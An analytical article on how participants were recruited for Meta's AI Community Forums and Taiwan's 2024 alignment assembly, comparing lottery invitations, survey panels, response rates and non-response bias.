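# Lottery recruitment and control groups in public deliberations on AI: Meta's Community Forums and Taiwan's alignment assembly

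## What a lottery-recruited deliberation is, and where it has been used on AI

A lottery-recruited deliberation is a meeting of ordinary members of the public, chosen at least partly by chance, who study a question, discuss it with one another and report their views to whoever commissioned the event. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Governments have convened them for decades. In 2023 Nick Clegg, president of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook, announced a forum on generative AI. His announcement, *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, cited earlier deliberations on constitutional change in Ireland, disaster and population policy in Uganda, and electoral reform in parts of Canada. Since 2022 Meta and the government of Taiwan have held mini-publics on digital technology, asking participants, for instance, how humanlike a chatbot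 should be or whether platforms should label AI-generated content.

Organizers describe the participants in these events as random or representative, but the meaning of both words varies between events. In Taiwan, "random" refers mainly to the invitation, which was texted to randomly chosen phone numbers, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. Meta's 2023 forum instead recruited from an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to answer surveys for the polling firm YouGov (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The organizers then divided the interested panelists between the deliberation and a control group, whose members answered both surveys but did not deliberate. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this division as random.

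The term "representative" is used even more loosely. For the Taiwanese ministry, it meant that the people selected matched the national population by gender, age and place of residence. For Meta's forum, it meant that YouGov gave some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matched each country's population by age, gender and education. A group that matches the population in either way can still hold unusual opinions about AI.

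### Sortition and its two lotteries

Sortition is the selection of people for a public task by lottery instead of by election or appointment. Its defenders argue that it is fair, because when everyone has the same chance of a seat, money, connections and enthusiasm don't help anyone get one, and the organizer cannot choose friends. They also argue that it is representative, because a large enough random draw will tend to include a society's groups and opinions in roughly their true proportions, including those that nobody thought to check.

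*Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on what it would mean to govern AI democratically, relies on the second reason. It equates sortition with stratified sampling, describes the selected group as a representative microcosm of the affected population, and bases the group's democratic legitimacy on that resemblance. It also recommends sortition as a remedy for self-selection, the tendency of open consultations to attract people who already care about the subject. This last claim needs qualifying, because most real cases involve two lotteries, and people choose whether to take part between the first and the second.

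The first lottery decides who receives an invitation, which most people ignore or decline. The second selects participants from those who accept, usually by stratified random selection. The organizer groups the volunteers by characteristics such as age, sex and region, then draws at random within each group to match that group's share of the population. In Taiwan, the ministry used both lotteries. It sent 200,000 texts, received 1,760 valid responses, and selected participants from among the respondents.

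The two reasons for sortition, equal chances and a representative group, conflict at the second draw. Suppose that 100 people under 40 and 300 people over 40 volunteer, and that population shares call for 50 of each. A younger volunteer then has a one in two chance of being selected, and an older volunteer one in six. These unequal chances produce the right mix of ages, but they don't correct for other differences between volunteers and the population. If the younger volunteers are unusually keen on technology, the younger participants will be too. Only the chance of being invited remains equal, and only among people the invitation could reach.

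Not everyone in Taiwan's assembly was chosen by lottery. The organizers also deliberately recruited roughly 50 digital professionals by sending the questionnaire to digital and news media companies and circulating it on social networks. A member of the digital minister's office nonetheless told Britain's Policy Lab that the event was "statistically representative of the entire Taiwan", according to the transcript *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024) on SayIt, a public archive of Taiwanese government meetings. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, called the participants "a microcosm of our population" in another transcript, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Matching participants to the population on three characteristics is not enough by itself to support either description.

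### Deliberative Polling, step by step

Meta's forums and Taiwan's assembly all follow Deliberative Polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s and now directs from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. An ordinary poll records what people think on the spot, often about matters they have never considered. Deliberative Polling tries to estimate what the public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*).

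Participants answer a survey before they see any materials. In Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, they rated statements from 0 to 10, with a "no opinion" option. Goyal and colleagues count 71 opinion questions in the 2022 forum and 44 in the 2023 forum. Participants then receive briefing materials, vetted for balance by an advisory committee, that set out each proposal with arguments for and against. The 2023 agenda had 38 proposals, including some on whether chatbots should disclose that they are bots and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships.

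The organizers next assign participants at random to small groups, which discuss the proposals. Random assignment makes one-sided groups less likely, which matters because, as Goyal and colleagues note, earlier research found that discussion among like-minded people can push them toward more extreme views. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a plenary session for all the groups. Small-group and plenary sessions may alternate several times. At the end, everyone answers the first survey's opinion questions again.

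The process produces two distributions of participants' opinions, one from before the deliberation and one from after. Participants are not asked to reach agreement or draft recommendations. Chang and colleagues stress that unchanged opinions matter too, since people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This format makes results easy to compare, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the proposals, because participants rate other people's ideas and the only text they write together is a question for the experts.

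Gelauff and colleagues list five hours of scheduled small-group time for the 2022 forum, 3.8 hours for the 2023 forum and two hours for Taiwan's assembly. In a Taiwanese group of ten, two hours allows at most twelve minutes of speech per person across four subtopics, and instructions and question-writing reduce that further.

### What the Stanford platform does

Fishkin's center organized more than 50 in-person deliberations between 1990 and 2017, which required travel, venues and trained moderators. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, in use since 2018, instead holds deliberations by video in a web browser, without a human moderator. By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had used it.

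Participants open a common link, and an algorithm fills one room after another with people picked at random from those waiting, ideally 8 to 15 to a room. Latecomers tend to end up together in the last rooms, so the assignment is fully random only if everyone is punctual. Microphones stay muted until someone clicks a button to speak. Each speaker has 45 seconds, and others who want to speak join a queue that the whole room can see. Participants can also interrupt for 15 seconds, which they mostly do to report a technical problem or ask for clarification.

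The platform also prompts people who are quiet. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, it messages everyone in the room, inviting them to contribute. It sends a private message to any participant who has said nothing for about three minutes. Some messages contain the argument from the briefing materials that the group has discussed least. The platform skips some prompts at random, which lets the developers estimate whether prompting works. A group can vote to move to the next proposal, and the platform moves the group on if it takes too long. In the last 15 minutes, participants propose questions for the experts, rank them, edit them and choose two.

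Software flags possible abuse to human supervisors, who decide what to do. It follows a rule from Fishkin's instructions to human moderators and does not correct false statements. Factual correction therefore depends on the briefing materials and the experts.

A Finnish trial cited by Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. In the US part of a 2025 forum on AI glasses, over 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part, but 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The prompts that present a neglected argument may be one source of that impression.

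### The events

Meta began with a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation, which had 257 participants in five countries, according to Meta's list of its forums. That December, a far larger forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual-reality spaces) tested the format that the later forums used, though its subject was not AI.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Sponsor | Topic | Control group |
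|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 32 countries | 6,342 | Meta | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | Yes |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | Meta | AI chatbots | Yes (1,108) |
| 23 March 2024 | Taiwan | 447 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | AI and information integrity | None reported |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Meta | AI agents | Yes (about 1,000) |
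| November 2025 | India, US | 503 | Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash, Microsoft | AI agents | Not stated |
| November 2025 | India, US | 580 | Meta | AI wearables | Yes |

The forums' topic shifted from chatbots to agents as the technology developed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes agents as AI that performs actions on a user's behalf, and the 2024 participants discussed how proactive agents should be. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, puts that year's control group at about 1,000 people. Neither Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* nor Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* mentions a control group for the 2025 industry-wide forum.

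Participant numbers differ between sources, mostly because of differences in who is counted. Reports usually give the number of people who completed both surveys, whereas Gelauff and colleagues count everyone assigned to at least one room, which gives 7,863 instead of 6,342 for 2022. Liu's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that in Taiwan 447 people attended both sessions and 436 of them also completed both surveys. The figures for the wearables forum are harder to reconcile. The Stanford lab's country reports give 319 participants for the United States and 261 for India, while Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives 300 and 250.

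Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab was involved in every event in the table, and its researchers wrote or co-wrote much of the published analysis. This makes the events easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence for the method comes from the people who run it. Meta selected the four countries for 2023. The lab has also worked on legislation. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event, again with control groups, at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law.

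### How Taiwan's alignment assemblies began

In AI research, alignment means getting AI systems to act in accordance with people's intentions and interests. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs uses the term "alignment assembly" for a public consultation intended to serve that end, in which people say what they want and fear from AI and the organizers pass the answers to policymakers and developers. The ministry reports in *Alignment Assemblies* that it joined the Alignment Assemblies project in May 2023 as a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project, an international nongovernmental organization.

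The name "alignment assembly" describes a purpose and doesn't imply any particular way of recruiting participants. According to a transcript on SayIt, one assembly, held with OpenAI, included a survey of 1,000 US participants and an online tool for ranking competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. The March 2024 assembly was a Deliberative Poll organized by National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University with Stanford's lab. Liu credits the Collective Intelligence Project with the wider partnership but does not list it as an organizer of the poll. The Project also helped vet the briefing materials for the industry-wide forum of 2025.

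Taiwan's first deliberative workshops under the program did not recruit by lottery. The Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned two, in Taipei in August 2023 and in Tainan that September, which drew 95 people in total. Most were volunteers who had contributed to the Ideathon, a government ideas competition, and the rest were experts and scholars invited by the organizers. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design. An online opinion poll with 403 voters helped set the agenda. In *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, the ministry acknowledges that participants came from specific target groups and suggests that future events on similar topics pay more attention to representativeness. The ministry had sent its 200,000 text messages by March 2024.

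## Choosing whom to invite: random phone numbers and survey panels

The organizer of a deliberation excludes some people before any lottery takes place by choosing a sampling frame, the list of people or set of phone numbers from which to draw. Text messages can reach only people with mobile phones, and a polling firm can invite only the people on its panel. A lottery can give everyone in the frame a known chance of being invited, but sending more invitations will not reach anyone outside it.

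Researchers can correct for unequal chances of being invited only if they know what those chances were. For example, if one person was twice as likely as another to receive an invitation, researchers can count the first person's answers half as much.

How far an incomplete frame distorts a result depends on how many people it leaves out and how different their opinions are. For an average or a percentage, the error is:

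(share of the population outside the frame) × (result inside the frame − result outside it)

Suppose that 10% of adults are outside the frame, and that 80% of the adults inside it want platforms to label AI-generated content, compared with 50% of those outside. A survey of everyone in the frame would give 80%, but the true figure is 77%, so the error is three percentage points. If 90% of adults were outside the frame and opinions in each group were the same, the error would be 27 points. Organizers can usually estimate the share of adults they have left out, but they rarely know how those people would have answered.

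### Addresses, phone numbers and panels

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assemblies of people randomly selected from the wider population decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether companies may use people's data. Strictly, random selection from a population requires a list of everyone in it. Organizers often can't get one, so they use a substitute.

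Citizens' assemblies, which usually last longer than a Deliberative Poll and end in recommendations, often recruit by mail. The organizer sends letters to thousands or tens of thousands of randomly chosen households, asking for volunteers. An address list covers nearly everyone with a fixed home, including people who have no phone or internet connection. But if each household may send only one volunteer, a person who lives alone has a better chance of being selected than someone who shares a home with four other adults. Letters are also slow and expensive, and an organizer working in several countries needs a usable address list in each.

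Software can generate random phone numbers, so organizers don't need a list of people. A text costs little, arrives at once and usually goes to one person's own phone, which avoids the household problem. But a mobile number gives little indication of who owns it, so organizers can't send extra invitations to neighborhoods where few people respond, as they could with addresses.

Polling firms offer two kinds of panel. For a probability-based panel, the firm draws addresses or phone numbers at random, invites the people it reaches to join, and then surveys the members repeatedly. Nobody can sign up uninvited, and some firms provide internet access to members who lack it. These panels are expensive to build, so they exist in relatively few countries and tend to be small, which is a problem for an organizer who needs hundreds of people to give up a weekend.

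An opt-in panel is larger and cheaper because its members sign themselves up, usually for small rewards. Nobody can calculate the chance that a particular adult will join one. The firm running the panel can draw names from it at random, but this gives an equal chance only to people who have already signed up.

### Taiwan's text message

Taiwan's organizers texted 200,000 mobile numbers, which Liu describes as randomly generated. Tang, the digital minister at the time, said that about 170,000 of the texts arrived. That is a high success rate for random digits. Taiwanese mobile numbers are 09 followed by eight digits, which allows 100 million combinations, and the Taipei Times (2024) reported about 29.73 million mobile phone users that June. Purely random digits would have reached a working phone less than a third of the time, so the organizers or the phone companies probably limited the draw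 to numbers, or blocks of numbers, in use.

The wording of the text survives because someone submitted it to Cofacts, a Taiwanese service where volunteers check suspicious messages. In the text, the ministry announced that it and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University would hold an online citizens' deliberative assembly about using AI to make information more reliable, on the afternoon of March 23. The ministry invited the recipient to register by filling in a form. The link began with gov.tw, the government's domain, and led to a questionnaire on SurveyCake, an online survey service.

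Tang later described the text as asking one simple question: how people felt about information integrity online and what to do about it. The message on Cofacts contains no such question, although the questionnaire behind the link may have. The wording affects who replies. More people might answer a single question about false information than accept an invitation to spend a Saturday afternoon discussing AI with a ministry and a university, and those who accept probably already find the subject interesting.

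#### Why the sender mattered

The recipient had good reason to be suspicious, because an unexpected text with a link to a form looks much like a phishing text. According to Focus Taiwan (2026), prosecutors indicted 24 people over a phishing ring from 2024 that police called the largest they had ever dismantled in Taiwan. The ring used text messages to defraud at least 107 victims of NT$4.5 million (about US$143,000).

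The ministry had set up a sender number, 111, to address the problem. Only government agencies can send texts from it, under an arrangement with the phone companies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs in *President Tsai launches 111 Government SMS Platform*. The Cofacts volunteer thought the invitation was very probably genuine because it came from 111, its link used the government's domain, and the ministry was advertising the same event on its website.

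Tang argued that people could trust the text because they knew that 111 meant the government. But the number was still new in March 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in *The 111 Government SMS Platform Sent Out Over 4 Million Messages* that agencies had sent about 4.32 million texts from it by the end of January, mostly about matters such as utility bills, overdue taxes and fines. Even if each text had gone to a different phone, only about one mobile number in seven would have received one, so many people who received the invitation had probably never had a text from 111 before.

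Fraudsters later used illegal 2G base stations to send fake texts that appeared to come from 111. The ministry responded by starting each genuine text with the agency's name and the last three digits of the recipient's phone number, a change it announced in *111 Government-Exclusive Shortcode Messages Further Upgraded to Include the Last Three Digits*. Organizers who recruit by text will need similar safeguards.

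A government sender may also affect which people reply. One of the assembly's four subtopics was whether the government should supervise large platforms more closely or leave them to regulate themselves. People who distrust the government are probably less likely to open its link and less likely to want it to supervise platforms. If so, the government's name reassured some recipients but also biased the group toward supervision. The organizers could have tested this by sending some invitations in the university's name.

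#### Who was missed and who was favored

Nearly everyone in Taiwan can be reached by mobile phone. Taiwan News reported that in a 2025 survey by the communications regulator, 2% of respondents used only a landline, rising to 5.9% of those aged 66 and over. A larger group could not use the link. In 2024, 88.39% of adults used the internet, according to the *Overview of Internet Usage* by TWNIC, which manages Taiwan's internet domain names. The questionnaire and the discussion were both online, so roughly one adult in nine had no practical way to take part. If support for a proposal were 30 points lower among those adults than among everyone else, leaving them out would raise measured support by about 3.5 points.

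People with several mobile numbers were more likely to be invited. In June 2019 Taiwan had 124 mobile numbers for every 100 people, according to *108 年持有手機民眾數位機會調查報告*, a survey report on mobile phone owners. In 2024 it had 29.73 million numbers for about 23.4 million people, or roughly 127 per 100. If the 170,000 delivered texts were spread evenly over those numbers, a person with one number had about a one in 175 chance of receiving a text, and a person with two had about a one in 87 chance. Weighting could correct for this if respondents were asked how many numbers they have, but Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs mentions only gender, age and region in its account of the weighting.

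Tang has called the method a "lottocracy", in which anyone randomly selected to receive the text becomes a representative, like a juror. The comparison is misleading because a text is easy to ignore, unlike a compulsory jury summons, and there was only about one valid response for every 100 texts delivered. Tang has also said that the sampling was at least as rigorous as that of the best polls. This is a fair claim about how the organizers chose whom to text, but not about the group that replied.

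### How many of Taiwan's participants came by lottery

Besides sending random texts, the organizers used the same questionnaire link to recruit digital professionals for the assembly through companies and social networks. Statisticians call this purposive sampling, which means seeking out people with a particular characteristic rather than selecting them at random. It can be a sensible way to include specialist knowledge, as long as the organizer records how each person was recruited.

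The ministry provisionally planned to recruit about 50 professionals and put them in five groups of their own. On the day, 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners. At about ten people per group, that makes roughly 120 practitioners. Tang gave Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI the same number, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*.

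Digital practitioners submitted 573 of the 1,760 valid responses, so the organizers could have filled the seven additional groups with practitioners who had answered the text message. The extra groups therefore don't prove that the organizers recruited more people through companies. But because everyone used the same link, the 573 may include people who heard about the event from an employer or on social media.

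Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes the assembly's participants inconsistently. In one passage of its report, it states that it recruited 436 people through random text messages and about 50 practitioners in addition. That would make about 486 people, yet only 447 attended both sessions. In *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, the ministry calls all 450 or so participants "everyday citizens", but on another page it lists experts, scholars, citizens, communities and digital professionals among them.

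If the organizers recruited 50 professionals as planned and all of them attended, roughly 397 of the 447 participants joined through the text message. If instead everyone in the 12 practitioner groups came through companies and social networks, the number is roughly 325.

Even the lower estimate may be too high, because some people may have registered by a third route. The Cofacts volunteer noticed that the ministry's public event page linked to the same SurveyCake form, so anyone who found the page could apparently register without receiving a text. Liu's entry on Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, classifies the assembly as open to all but also lists its recruitment method as a random sample. The organizers may have identified and removed these registrations, but the ministry's report does not mention this.

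Most participants probably came through the text message, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to give an exact number. The percentages in the ministry's report combine the 32 general groups with the others. The organizers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing separate results for the general groups, which would exclude most of the people they recruited deliberately.

### YouGov's panels and Meta's forums

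For Meta's 2023 forum, YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each of the four countries. It asked them whether they were interested in a series of online discussions and would share their email addresses with Stanford. Everyone who agreed had volunteered twice, once by joining a survey panel and once by agreeing to the discussions. Randomly dividing these volunteers into a deliberation group and a control group made the two groups comparable with each other, but could not make either more representative of the public.

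Chang and colleagues use the term "sampling frame" in an unusual sense. Their US frame is a file of people drawn from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. YouGov used this file as a statistical model of the population and compared its respondents with it in order to weight them, but did not invite anyone from the file to the forum. In the usual sense, the sampling frame was YouGov's panel.

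Using survey panels let one firm, YouGov, recruit in four countries at once. In many countries, its panels have millions of members. The organizers wanted 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many. YouGov also had email addresses for everyone who expressed interest, so it could survey a control group again without finding new people.

The baseline survey may be the survey panel's greatest advantage. YouGov questioned people before they decided whether to take part, so researchers can compare the opinions of those who joined with those of people who declined. Taiwan's organizers knew only the phone numbers of the people who ignored the text. Because so few people replied, self-selection could be as severe in Taiwan as in an opt-in panel, and it is harder to study.

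The disadvantage is that a baseline survey of panelists cannot show how panelists differ from everyone else. Even a panel of several million leaves out the great majority of American adults. Under the formula above, almost all of the difference in opinion between panelists and other people therefore remains in the result, unless weighting removes it. Chang and colleagues state that their weighted results generalize to each country's population. This is true only if panelists hold the same opinions about AI as other people of the same age, gender and education.

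That assumption is hard to meet for a forum about chatbots, because people who answer online surveys for fun or rewards are likely to be comfortable with new technology. Depending on the country, 59.5% to 64.2% of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the deliberation, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The panel may not be the only reason for this high usage, because people who already used chatbots were probably more willing to spend a weekend discussing them.

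Stanford's lab has worked with YouGov on more than a dozen projects since the late 2000s. Chang and colleagues include the 2022 metaverse forum among them, so YouGov had a role in that event, but it may not have recruited participants in all 32 countries.

How the later forums recruited people is less clear. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a Community Forum that began with a baseline survey of 1,068 people and had 570 people in its treatment and control groups. The procedure resembles the one used in 2023, and the event may have been the Indian part of the 2024 forum, but those numbers don't show which polling firm or sampling frame was used. For the industry-wide forum of 2025, Meta lists a "representative sample" of 503 people. That label doesn't show the sampling frame either, because organizers have used it both for people recruited by text message in Taiwan and for YouGov's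 panelists.

### AI agents in online panels

Since the 2023 forum, online panels have faced the new problem that some respondents may not be people. Researchers have shown that agents built on large language models can complete surveys and pass the standard quality checks. Such agents could also collect the rewards for completing surveys, possibly under many names.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* measured how often AI agents take online surveys, using 5,200 respondents from 10 providers. It identified agents with an automated check of each respondent's computing environment, which had distinguished agents from people perfectly in a pilot test, and also looked for six behavioral signs. Agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon MTurk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, and 1% or less with every other provider. The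 agents it detected behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like language models.

Differences between human respondents mattered several times more. Firms that recruit and run their own panels supplied better answers on nearly every measure than marketplaces that resell access to other firms' respondents. YouGov runs its own panels, which is mildly reassuring about Meta's choice of supplier. The study also found evidence that people used language models to help answer questions, especially difficult or open-ended ones. However, low detection rates are reassuring only while the check works, and agents are improving quickly.

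Live discussion ought to make fraud harder, because a participant in a Deliberative Poll has to join a video call and talk with strangers for hours, which a program built to fill in forms cannot do. But there appears to be no published test of whether live video keeps AI agents out. Software can now generate a convincing face and voice in real time. The Stanford platform prompts people who stay silent, but a prompt doesn't establish that anyone is there. And a real person who takes part in every discussion can still have a chatbot complete the surveys that organizers use to calculate the results.

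Taiwan's text messages offered a different kind of protection. People could not request invitations, so someone who wanted to register hundreds of fake participants would have needed to control many of the phone numbers drawn. The public link to the questionnaire weakened this protection, because a fraudster could have used it without receiving a text.

Video can't screen agents out of a control group, because its members only answer surveys. Suppose that the real people in a control group shift by four points between the two surveys, perhaps because of news events, while agents make up 10% of the group and give the same answers both times. The measured shift would be 3.6 points, so the organizers would overestimate the deliberation's effect by 0.4 points. At the 1% rate found outside MTurk, the error would be only 0.04 points.

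## Counting acceptance, turnout and drop-out

A recruitment rate means little until the organizer states its denominator. Four rates are useful for following people through a deliberation:

- Acceptance rate: people who say they are willing to take part ÷ people invited
- Turnout rate: people who attend and complete the process ÷ willing people given a place
- Drop-out rate: people who start but do not finish ÷ people who start
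- Overall yield: people who complete the process ÷ people first contacted

If everyone who accepts gets a place, the overall yield is the acceptance rate multiplied by the turnout rate. But organizers often turn volunteers away to balance the sample or to form a control group. This lowers the yield even when people are just as willing to take part.

### Taiwan's 200,000 texts

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent 200,000 texts, of which about 170,000 arrived, and counted 1,760 valid responses. That is a response rate of 0.88% for texts sent, or 1.04% for those that arrived. The acceptance rate may be lower, because the ministry chose participants from the respondents who were willing to attend, and some of the 1,760 may have filled in the questionnaire but declined the invitation.

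The 447 people who attended both sessions and the 436 who also completed both surveys each amount to about 0.22% of the texts sent. The 447 are also 25% of the 1,760 people who responded. The turnout rate is unknown because the ministry does not report how many people it offered a place. Turnout was 25% if it offered one to all 1,760, and 89% if it offered only 500 places.

These percentages are upper bounds on the response to the texts, because some respondents may have come by other routes. If none of the 573 digital practitioners who responded came through a text, the texts produced 1,187 responses, or 0.59%. Of the 436 people who completed both surveys, 104 did digital work. Excluding them leaves 332 people, or 0.17%. Both figures would be lower still if any of the remaining people registered through the public event page.

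Tang has said that the assembly received "thousands of valid responses", but the ministry reported 1,760. The ministry's figure is more credible because it is exact and comes with a breakdown by occupation. However, the ministry's report lists 233 men and 213 women, ten more people than the total of 436. The percentages beside those numbers fit 223 men, so the 233 is probably a misprint.

### YouGov's 16,344 survey respondents

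For Meta's 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues published counts for nearly every stage. The last three columns below are calculated from their table.

| Country | Surveyed | Interested | Invited | Completed | Interested ÷ surveyed | Completed ÷ invited (turnout) | Interest × turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4,003 | 1,533 | 1,061 | 336 | 38.3% | 31.7% | 12.1% |
| Germany | 4,272 | 1,296 | 1,005 | 402 | 30.3% | 40.0% | 12.1% |
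| Spain | 3,987 | 1,290 | 940 | 414 | 32.4% | 44.0% | 14.3% |
| United States | 4,082 | 1,357 | 968 | 393 | 33.2% | 40.6% | 13.5% |
| Total | 16,344 | 5,476 | 3,974 | 1,545 | 33.5% | 38.9% | 13.0% |

Saying yes in a survey takes little effort and can be a poor predictor of turnout. Brazilians were the most likely to express interest but the least likely to turn up. Germans were the least likely to express interest, but enough of them followed through that both countries ended at 12.1%.

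The organizers seem to have expected a lower turnout than they got. Inviting about 1,000 people per country to reach a target of 200 would make sense if they expected around 20% to take part.

Chang and colleagues also report an overall participation rate of 9.4%, the share of all survey respondents who completed the forum. This understates how many people were willing, because the organizers put 1,502 of the interested respondents in the control group and never invited them. Since the assignment was random, these respondents would probably have completed the forum at about the same rate as those invited. That would have added about 584 people, for a total of roughly 2,129, or 13% of everyone surveyed. Multiplying 33.5% by 38.9% also gives 13%.

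The report's text and table differ in a few places. The text gives the number surveyed in Spain as 3,897, but the table's 3,987 fits both the overall total and the reported Spanish participation rate, so the text probably has two digits swapped. The text also says 399 people completed the forum in Germany and 413 in Spain, compared with 402 and 414 in the table. These lower counts reduce the total to 1,541, which is why the text gives turnout as 38.8% instead of 38.9%. Goyal and colleagues analyzed 1,529 participants from the same forum. None of these differences changes the overall turnout rate by more than half a percentage point.

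### Why 0.2% and 9.4% are not comparable

Meta's percentage is more than 40 times Taiwan's, but the two have different denominators, so the ratio doesn't show how much better Meta's recruitment worked. Taiwan's denominator consists of phone numbers, most of them belonging to people who had never agreed to answer questions, while Meta's consists of people who had already joined a survey panel and had just answered a survey.

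To put Meta's forum on the same footing, researchers would need to multiply four rates:

(share of people who join the panel when asked) × (share of panelists asked who answer the baseline survey) × (share interested) × (turnout)

The last two together come to 13%. Chang and colleagues do not report the first two, and the first may be impossible to calculate for an opt-in panel, since nobody knows how many people saw and ignored an advertisement for it. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people join when asked and 30% of panelists answer the survey. The result would be 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.13, or about 0.2%, the same as in Taiwan.

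A fairer comparison for Taiwan is a mini-public that also began by inviting strangers. *Invited but not selected*, by Devillers, Vrydagh and colleagues, reports that organizers of a citizens' panel on transport in Brussels invited 8,000 randomly chosen residents, and 377 accepted. That is 4.7%, more than five times Taiwan's response rate. The topic, the invitation and the time required all differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text messages, but it suggests that Taiwan's rate was low even for this kind of recruitment.

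### How much bias a low rate allows

Non-response bias arises when people who take part hold different opinions from people who do not. The average opinion of everyone contacted is a mixture of the two groups, weighted by their sizes. Subtracting that average from the participants' average gives the bias:

(share not responding) × (result among responders − result among non-responders)

Here "responding" means completing the whole process, so the formula covers both people who ignored the invitation and people who accepted but didn't attend. It doesn't cover people outside the sampling frame, whose exclusion adds a separate error.

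Suppose that 70% of participants think AI has a positive impact on their lives, compared with 50% of the people who did not take part. The bias is this 20-point gap multiplied by the share of people who did not take part. With Taiwan's yield of 0.22%, that share is 99.78%, so the bias is almost exactly 20 percentage points. With a yield of 9.4%, it is 18.1 points. Even if the two yields were comparable, the higher one would remove only about two points of bias, and halving the bias would require a yield of 50%.

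A low yield does not prove that a result is wrong, because there would be no bias at any yield if participants and non-participants held the same opinions. But when the yield is low, readers can infer almost nothing about non-participants from the participants' answers alone. If 70% of participants agree with a statement and participants are 9.4% of those contacted, the share of everyone contacted who agree could be anywhere from 6.6%, if no non-participants agree, to 97.2%, if they all do. At a yield of 0.22%, the range is from 0.2% to 99.9%. Narrowing the range requires evidence or assumptions about non-participants.

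When few people take part, small differences in willingness can also make the group very unrepresentative. Suppose half the population is enthusiastic about AI, and 0.30% of the enthusiasts take part, compared with 0.14% of everyone else. The overall yield would be 0.22%, as in Taiwan, but this difference of 0.16 percentage points would make enthusiasts 68% of the participants. If 80% of the population took part, enthusiasts could make up at most 62.5% of the participants, even if every one of them came.

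Meta's baseline survey could reveal part of this bias if YouGov also asked the opinion questions to the 10,868 people who weren't interested in the forum and the 2,429 who were invited but did not complete it. Chang and colleagues instead compare participants with the control group. Everyone in the control group had also expressed interest, so this comparison cannot show how the interested third of respondents differed from the rest.

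### Drop-out and the other forums

Organizers have published less about recruitment for the other forums. According to the lab's announcement, *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, 14 survey firms recruited the participants for the 2022 metaverse forum, but the announcement doesn't include the number of people invited. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) puts the 2024 control group at 1,033 people, but the lab's summary of that forum has no invitation count either. The closest figure to a recruitment rate is in Serban's account of a forum in India, where 53% of the people who answered the baseline survey were in the treatment and control groups, but the account doesn't give a separate figure for each group. The available figures for the 2025 forums cover only participants.

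Drop-out is easier to estimate, because comparing the reported samples with Gelauff and colleagues' count of room assignments shows roughly how many people started but did not finish.

| Event | Assigned to a room | Reported sample | Reported ÷ assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | 7,863 | 6,342 | 80.7% |
| AI chatbots, 2023 | 1,602 | 1,545 | 96.4% |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 468 | 436 | 93.2% |
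| AI agents, 2024 | 911 | 887 | 97.4% |
| AI agents (industry-wide), 2025 | 535 | 503 | 94.0% |
| AI wearables, 2025 | 600 | 580 | 96.7% |

Except in the 2022 forum, nearly all the losses came before the discussions began. In 2023, about 2,370 of the 3,974 people invited never entered a room, and only 57 of those who did are missing from the final sample. In 2022, almost one in five people are missing from the final count. Meta puts that forum's sample at 6,488 rather than 6,342, which would reduce the loss only slightly. Some of these losses may not be real, because a person who switched devices or mistyped an email address could appear on the platform under two usernames.

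Someone who completed the second survey may have missed part of the event. The platform recorded 3,243 hours in rooms for the 1,602 people in the 2023 forum, an average of 2.0 hours each out of 3.8 scheduled. In 2022 the average was 2.4 hours out of five. Late arrivals and groups that finished early explain some of the shortfall, but many people probably skipped sessions. When Chang and colleagues describe who received the second survey, they mention attending the event but no minimum number of sessions.

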